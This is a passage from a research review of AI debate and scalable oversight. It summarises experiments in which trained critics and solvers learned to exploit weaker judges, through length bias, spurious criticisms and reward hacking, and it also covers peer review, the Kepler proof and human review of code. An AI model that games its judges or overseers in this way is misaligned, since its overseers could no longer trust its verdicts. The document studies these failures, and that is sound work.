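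These results support the fourth premise, at least for mathematics and a judge not far behind the solver. They also show why experiments with instructed debaters may not predict what trained ones will do. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and these solvers reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. The researchers also told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but critics received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by late in training they rarely conceded that one was right. Kenton and colleagues consider overriding a prompt a mild test, because bad behaviour that a model has learned may be harder to override.

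### When critics exploit the judge

The success depended on limiting the length of criticisms. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think training through debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

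With a 150-word limit, a critic may not have room to explain a subtle error, and this problem would probably grow with the capability gap. An expert reviewing another expert's work can refer to a shared concept by name, but a critic addressing a novice may have to explain the concept before explaining the mistake.

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, although the solver's accuracy rose. Like theirs, the experiment used mathematics problems and a weaker model as judge, but the model being trained could already solve most of the problems, and the experimenters limited the length of its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues think the easier problems led to that limit, which made the experiment less realistic. Their own early runs also ended with a dominant critic, so the two sets of results conflict less than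 their main findings suggest.

The solver's accuracy can improve while the judge gets worse, because training only needs the judge to favour correct solutions over wrong ones. For example, a judge might approve 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones at first, but only 15% and 5% after critics learn to exploit him. Correct solutions were twice as likely as wrong ones to win approval and are now three times as likely, so training still rewards the solver for being correct. But anyone who relied on the judge to decide which work to use would reject 85% of the correct solutions. Whether a judge has "held up" therefore depends on whether developers need his verdicts only for training or also to decide what to trust.

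Kenton and colleagues made the weaker judge in this experiment from the same model by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Models exploited this judge sooner, and its judgment deteriorated fastest without a critic. Adding a round in which the solver replied to the criticism raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. But the debates were poor, as critics often alleged errors that didn't exist and easily persuaded the weaker judge.

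Two further tests suggest that truth has less of an advantage than the main result implies. In one, the researchers rewarded the critic only when the judge reached the right verdict, and the critic improved slowly. The same model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when rewarded for that directly, so convincing this judge of the truth was evidently harder than recognizing it.

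In the other test, they trained on only a fifth of the problems, and hacking came sooner. They suggest that a judge makes much the same exploitable mistakes on many questions, while mathematical skills apply more narrowly. A solver that learns to factor polynomials gains little on geometry problems, but a trick that wins undeserved approval may work on both. If this is generally true, a model can learn to exploit the judge more easily than it can learn the subject.

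Having the solver write in short numbered steps didn't help either. When Kenton and colleagues tried this, the solver's accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and declined faster. They suspect that the format interfered with the solver's reasoning. The experiment had no critic to point to a particular step, so it doesn't directly test the debate methods that rely on short steps. But it shows that judges don't necessarily check an argument better when it is split into short steps.

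Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and solver had similar designs and training data, and that a gap between people and superhuman AI could involve different kinds of failure. They also expect persuasive but false arguments to be harder to recognise in subjects where answers aren't clearly right or wrong. But they point out that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, a situation their experiment would match more closely.

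### Whether the gap or the judge matters more

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, they both lowered its quality and widened the gap between it and the solver. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) aims to separate these effects. If the gap determines the damage, even a good judge will fail once models get far enough ahead, as in the curves Engels and colleagues fitted. But if the judge's own quality determines it, developers can protect themselves by using a better judge.

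Wang trained two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. He paired them with eight judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations. Each judge saw a problem and a solution and answered only yes or no, without help from a critic. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the paper under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results.

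He measured a judge's quality before training as the chance that it would rate a random correct solution above a random wrong one. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge 0.5. He set each judge's acceptance threshold so that it initially approved 80% of correct solutions. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

| Judge (parameters) | Quality before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after 100–150 steps |
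|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.762 | 45% | 91% |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 0.759 | 43% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 0.740 | 45% | 99% |

Training raised the judges' approval without making the models detectably better at solving new problems. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any combination, and with the smallest OLMo judge it fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the larger model improved by about 5 points, so the judges' rewards had kept it from improving. The smaller model showed no clear improvement with either kind of reward.

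Wang compared the damage by measuring the fraction of wrong answers that a judge would have rejected at the start but later accepted. For the strongest judge, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by 31 points out of a possible 84, so this fraction was about 37%.

Across the 12 combinations, judges with higher initial quality tended to have a lower eventual fooled share (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The fooled share's correlation with the capability gap was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Initial quality predicted the outcome only roughly. Three judges with initial quality between 0.829 and 0.844 accepted 27% or 28% of wrong answers at first, but between 76% and 89% after models were trained to convince them. Even the best judge accepted about three times as many wrong answers after this training as before.

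Wang had also planned two comparisons in advance. In one, the smaller model was trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger model against the 7-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion judge had the larger lead over its model, so if the gap determined how quickly judges were fooled, it should have lasted at least as long as the other judge. But the share of cases in which it was fooled reached one half after about 26 training steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion judge. In the second comparison, the judge with the larger lead again reached one half sooner, after 19 steps instead of 37.

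These comparisons are only weak evidence against the gap as the explanation. Wang used one dataset, judges that did no reasoning, and two to four runs for each combination. He acknowledges that 12 combinations are too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of the gap. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. The one exception could solve about as many problems as the model it judged, so the results show little about judges that are much less capable than the models they judge.

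For human judges, the two explanations may have the same practical result. All four judges that faced both models were worse at judging the larger model's solutions. The smallest Qwen2.5 judge's score, for example, fell from 0.740 to 0.677. People would probably also get worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as AI systems produced more difficult work. A wider gap would then do harm by lowering the judge's quality, even if it had no separate effect.

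Wang's results still suggest a way to compare groups of human judges, since two groups with the same accuracy in a short experiment might differ greatly in how accurate they remain when a model is trained to convince them. A developer choosing between them would learn more by training a model against each group's verdicts and measuring how quickly the judges' accuracy falls than by adding questions to the original test.

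### Adding more judges

Voudouris and colleagues (2026), as described by Carro and colleagues, argue on theoretical grounds that systematic judge errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries could reduce this danger. It resembles the danger of a debater steering an argument towards a step that people always misjudge, except that here the model finds the step through training.

Voting removes only the mistakes that judges don't share. If three judges like the one in the earlier example make unrelated mistakes, a majority approves 0.7% of wrong answers instead of 5%, and the chance of approving at least one of eight wrong answers falls from 34% to about 6%. Training would then reinforce far fewer wrong answers, but still some.

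Juries of models have gained little from voting. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible three-judge jury drawn from five small language models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (89.55%), because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. A jury whose members make different mistakes might do better, but choosing one would require knowing which questions each judge gets wrong, which nobody knows in real use.

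The results varied more when Wang showed a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges fooled the Llama judge only 7% to 36% of the time, and those that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled it. A second judge from another model family could therefore catch many of the wrong answers that a model learns to give when trained against the first. But Wang did not train a model against both judges at once, and such training would reward the model for finding mistakes the judges share.

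People may gain more from juries, since groups of three who voted on Carro's debates were clearly more accurate after reading them than before. Discussion is riskier than voting. When Carro and colleagues had similar model judges deliberate, judges in a correct minority changed their answers more often than judges in a wrong minority, even when the correct ones had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

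Carro's debaters had no training against the panels, so these results don't show whether a human jury would hold up against debaters trained to convince it. None of the experiments trained debaters on the verdicts of the people who later judged them. Researchers could test this by dividing a pool of people into two groups, training debaters on one group's verdicts, and regularly measuring both groups' accuracy on questions with known answers. If only the first group's accuracy fell, the debaters would have learned that group's weaknesses, and developers could replace its members with new judges. If both groups' accuracy fell, the debaters would have learned to exploit mistakes that people share, and neither new judges nor larger juries would solve the problem.

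## How checking fares when the work takes experts weeks or years

People already check work that took experts months or years, and sometimes they later learn what they missed. This work is far larger than anything in the judging experiments. Few of these cases had anyone arguing the other side, so they mostly show how well people check long work without a debate.

### Errors planted in research papers

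In peer review, a journal asks other researchers to judge a paper before publishing it. Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary paper contains, so some experimenters have added errors themselves. Schroter and colleagues (2008) took reports of three randomised medical trials, removed the authors' names, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. They invited 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. In a similar experiment from 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight errors into one paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

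Journals usually combine several reviews, which should help. If each reviewer has an independent one-in-three chance of noticing each error, three reviewers together will find about 70% of them, or six out of nine. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

Reviewers probably didn't miss the errors for lack of reading time. A 5,000-word paper takes 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer could read it three times in an hour. But they had to find the errors without help, and some problems are easy to overlook, such as a missing explanation of how patients were assigned to treatments. The people who judged Ought's movie-review arguments had similar trouble noticing missing evidence.

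A good opposing debater would point to such errors, so these results may understate what reviewers could do in a debate. Researchers could test this by showing reviewers the same papers with a list of 18 alleged errors, nine real and nine invented. Reviewers who could tell the real errors from the invented ones would need help only with finding errors, which debate could provide, but a debater's accusations would be of little use to reviewers who couldn't.

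Other errors don't show in the paper. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* gives the example of a study that reports a relative risk of 1.70 instead of 1.07, so readers would think a treatment raised a risk by 70% rather than 7%. Reviewers seldom have the data or code that would reveal such a mistake, and realistically wouldn't have time to check them even if they did. They are in a similar position to a judge in the hidden-text design who hears from only one debater.

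Experimenters can count only the errors they know about. Schroter's papers may have contained others from the start, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the real reporting deficiencies in randomised trials. The researchers who ran those trials presumably weren't trying to mislead anyone, but a model that had learned which errors reviewers overlook could make those errors on purpose.

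### Reviewers who had already answered the question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used much better prepared judges. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors, who had spent months on those questions, to review what the agents wrote. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

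One question was how to detect from a model's internal workings that its accuracy was falling. After a few failed attempts, the agent concluded that no internal signal could show this. The reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap". Someone outside the field could understand this objection once an expert had made it, which is what the case for debate requires.

The agents had also consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the experts. One pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't rule out a better one. But the reviews mixed the fatal problems with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" where the experts rejected the work outright, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. A person relying on these reviews would still have needed to know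 which criticisms mattered.

Both papers were plainly poor, so the study doesn't show whether the experts would have caught a subtle error in a convincing one. The experts also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers found five cases in the agents' logs where a helper agent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to check its helpers' work, caught all five. If it had missed one, the experts would have had little chance of noticing from the finished paper.

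The review took days rather than minutes. If the original research took six months, or 1,040 hours, and the review took three eight-hour days, the ratio of research time to review time would be about 43. But the judges had also spent those six months learning about the question, and if that counts as preparation for judging, the ratio is close to 1. Developers can find judges like these only for questions that people have recently answered themselves.

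### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls can fill more than about 74% of space, the share filled by the usual pyramid of cannonballs. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It combined a long text with computer calculations, for which they had written more than 187,000 lines of code.

Twelve referees examined the proof of the Kepler conjecture for the *Annals of Mathematics*, mostly in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Hungary. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) quotes a foreword saying that they checked selected statements in detail and found them "essentially correct in every case tested". But they couldn't reliably check every step. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that the referees became exhausted and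 quit, and that full publication came nearly eight years after submission. The journal then adopted a policy that reviewers might not check the computer part of such proofs line by line.

The referees had missed a gap in an especially difficult part of the proof, called the main estimate. Hales and Ferguson had assumed, without a complete argument, that they only needed to consider certain simple shapes. Hales found the gap after publication, while rewriting the proof in more detail, and the repair filled about 13 pages.

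The conjecture was still true, so the referees had judged the conclusion correctly without verifying the whole argument. Under debate methods that rely on cross-examination, a critic who found the gap could have defeated this true conclusion. Developers deciding whether to rely on the theorem would have done better with the referees' general impression, at least this time. That impression would be much less reliable if the author had built the argument to look sound wherever referees were likely to test it.

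An earlier dispute over the same conjecture was closer to a debate. Around 1990, the mathematician Wu-Yi Hsiang claimed to have proved it. Hales published explicit counterexamples to Hsiang's work in 1994, and the argument went on for a few years before Hales prevailed. A counterexample is the kind of short, checkable objection that debate is meant to produce, yet experts took years to find the objections and settle the dispute. This is Hales's own account, and it describes a mistake that someone found, so it doesn't show how often mistakes go unnoticed.

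### What a formal proof leaves to human judgment

Hales was frustrated with the delay and in 2003 announced a project to have a computer check the whole proof. This required a formal proof, in which every step follows from basic axioms by fixed rules and the reader has no gaps to fill in. HOL Light, the main program the project used, has ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. A core of a few hundred lines of code applies them, and only statements produced by that core count as theorems.

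The project finished in 2014 after an estimated 20 work-years. Its proof scripts are about half a million lines long. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but the hardest of the separate calculations takes about 5,000 processor-hours. The team corrected hundreds of small errors, though some may have come from the rewritten version of the proof rather than the original. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) describe the mistake in the main estimate as the most significant error found.

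Nobody has to judge individual steps, so the argument's length no longer matters to a human judge. The author's skill at persuasion doesn't matter either, unless the author can exploit a fault in the checking program. For reasoning that can be formalised, this removes most of the difficulty debate is supposed to solve.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement says what they meant. In the Kepler project, a packing is a set of points, the centres of balls with a radius of 1, and any two of these points must be at least 2 apart. The theorem says that for every packing there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1, a sphere of radius *r* contains at most

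π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

of these points. With a radius of 10, the first term allows about 740 balls. The second allows for balls at the edge of the sphere, and it becomes insignificant in comparison as the sphere grows.

Suppose someone had typed 3 instead of 2 for the minimum distance. The balls could then have a radius of 1.5 without overlapping, and only about 296 of them would fit in the same volume even if they filled it completely. The limit of 740 would follow from a simple comparison of volumes. The proof would pass the computer's check, but it would not solve the problem that had been open since 1611.

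Hales kept the statement short and left out concepts such as volume and density, which would have needed further definitions. A mathematician can therefore read and understand it in a few minutes. A theorem in a more technical field might depend on hundreds of definitions, and an error in any of them could change its meaning. The judge would then have to read those definitions carefully, though this is still much less work than reading the proof.

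A formal proof also doesn't show that the original argument was correct. The Kepler team formalised a substantially different proof, so Hales and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the 1998 version was free of errors. A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is new or important, either. Scientific American reports that mathematicians who examined a result by GPT-6 Astra found it less original than it had first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

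### Hundreds of manuscripts in one day

AI systems have made formal proofs much easier to produce. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Finding the proof took about five times as long as formalising and checking it.

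The Navier–Stokes result also shows why people must read the statement. In OpenAI's account, a smooth external force acts on a fluid whose velocity grows without limit. A program can confirm that such a breakdown follows from the equations, but mathematicians have to decide whether a version with an external force answers the question they care about.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given a model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took computing power equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Many of the proofs, but not all, came with formal versions in Lean, a proof-checking program, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts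 From An Unreleased Model*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half of the results were released without full verification.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one had a sign error in an argument that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. In total, 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) had known problems soon after publication. This is a minimum, because it includes only the errors that OpenAI's internal audit had found by then. Independent mathematicians may need months or years to review the major claims, and the advisory group that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

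OpenAI had been more cautious with a smaller set of results. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it says that it helped formalise the proofs in Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness.

Proofs without formal versions are harder to check, even for their publisher. In February, OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its attempts were probably right, but it had to abandon one it had been confident in, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The October model was newer and probably stronger, so the same error rate may not apply.

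Some of the October manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The solution might still be correct, and a formal proof could show that without making it any clearer. Without one, even an expert in the subject might be unable to judge it.

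If a specialist needed two working weeks, or 80 hours, to check each of the 372 groups of results, checking them all would take almost 30,000 hours, or about 15 work-years. Each check would take about 27 times as long as the three hours of computing behind an average result, which shows how quickly unchecked work can accumulate when checking depends on people. The 27-fold ratio is not the time ratio used for the judging experiments, because nobody knows how long people would have needed to solve these problems.

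### Code that arrives faster than people review it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company where AI-written work arrived faster than people could check it. The study covered 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data ran from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests its engineers completed.

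The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these percentages to a company that started with 100 pull requests a month.

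| Human review of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. If each reviewer's total reviewing time stayed the same, the time per line fell by more than two thirds. He and colleagues recorded how long pull requests waited, not how many hours people spent on them, so the change in reviewing time is unknown.

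Errors did not clearly increase. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This might mean the skipped reviews would have caught few serious problems, or that the AI reviewers replaced them well. But the researchers caution that these measures miss some defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. A defect that takes six months to cause trouble wouldn't appear in a two-week comparison. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes.

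Open-source projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. That difference disappeared when each contributor, rather than each pull request, counted equally. But the review rate was below 30% for contributors classed as "fleet operators", whose work showed the strongest signs of automation. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review.

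Each of these changes was usually small enough for a colleague to understand. Human oversight declined because there were too many changes to review, even though the capability gap was probably modest. The judging experiments don't include this problem, because they give each judge a set number of questions and pay them to answer. A method that works in five minutes per question could still fail in practice if a developer has more questions than it has time to check at that rate.

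### Whether checking keeps pace with the size of the work

The sources give few figures for how many hours people spent checking, so most of the time ratios in the table depend on three assumptions: a medical trial takes two work-years of 2,000 hours each, a reviewer spends four hours on the report, and each Kepler referee spent a tenth of his working time on the proof for three years. Hales began trying approaches to the conjecture around 1989, so he and Ferguson could have spent at most about 18 work-years on it by 1998, even if both had worked on nothing else.

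| Work and checkers | Time to produce | Time to check | Time ratio | What the checkers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical trial, one journal reviewer | 4,000 hours (assumed) | 4 hours (assumed) | 1,000 | About two thirds of the planted major errors |
| AI research paper, expert on the same question | 1,040 hours for people (assumed) | 24 hours (assumed) | 43 | Unknown |
| Kepler proof, twelve referees | At most 18 work-years | 3.6 work-years (assumed) | At most 5 | A gap in the main estimate and an unknown number of small errors |
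| Kepler proof, formal check | At most 18 work-years | 20 work-years | At most 0.9 | Nothing known |

The largest piece of work has the lowest ratio, but its size may not be the reason. The Kepler conjecture was famous and earlier claimed proofs had failed, so mathematicians were willing to spend years checking a new one. Few three-month projects would attract twelve referees. The formal check also included rewriting the proof and building general mathematical tools, so it took more work than checking alone.

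In ordinary peer review, the ratio of working time to checking time probably rises with the size of the work. If a reviewer spends four hours on every paper, the ratio is 40 for a paper that took a 160-hour month and 500 for one that took a year. At the software company, the time available to check each change fell as the volume of work grew. Checking time seems to depend more on how much people care about the result and how many reviewers are available than on how long the work took.

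These cases can't test the claim that accuracy depends only on the time ratio, because they also differ in subject, the checkers' skill and how the errors were discovered. But they do show how far a five-minute judgment would be from normal practice. At a ratio of 5, the highest the Kepler referees could have had under these assumptions, checking three months of expert work would take 104 hours. With five minutes, the ratio is 6,240, about six times that of the journal reviewers, who found only a third of the major errors. A judge with so little time would need debaters or a formal proof to do nearly all of the searching.
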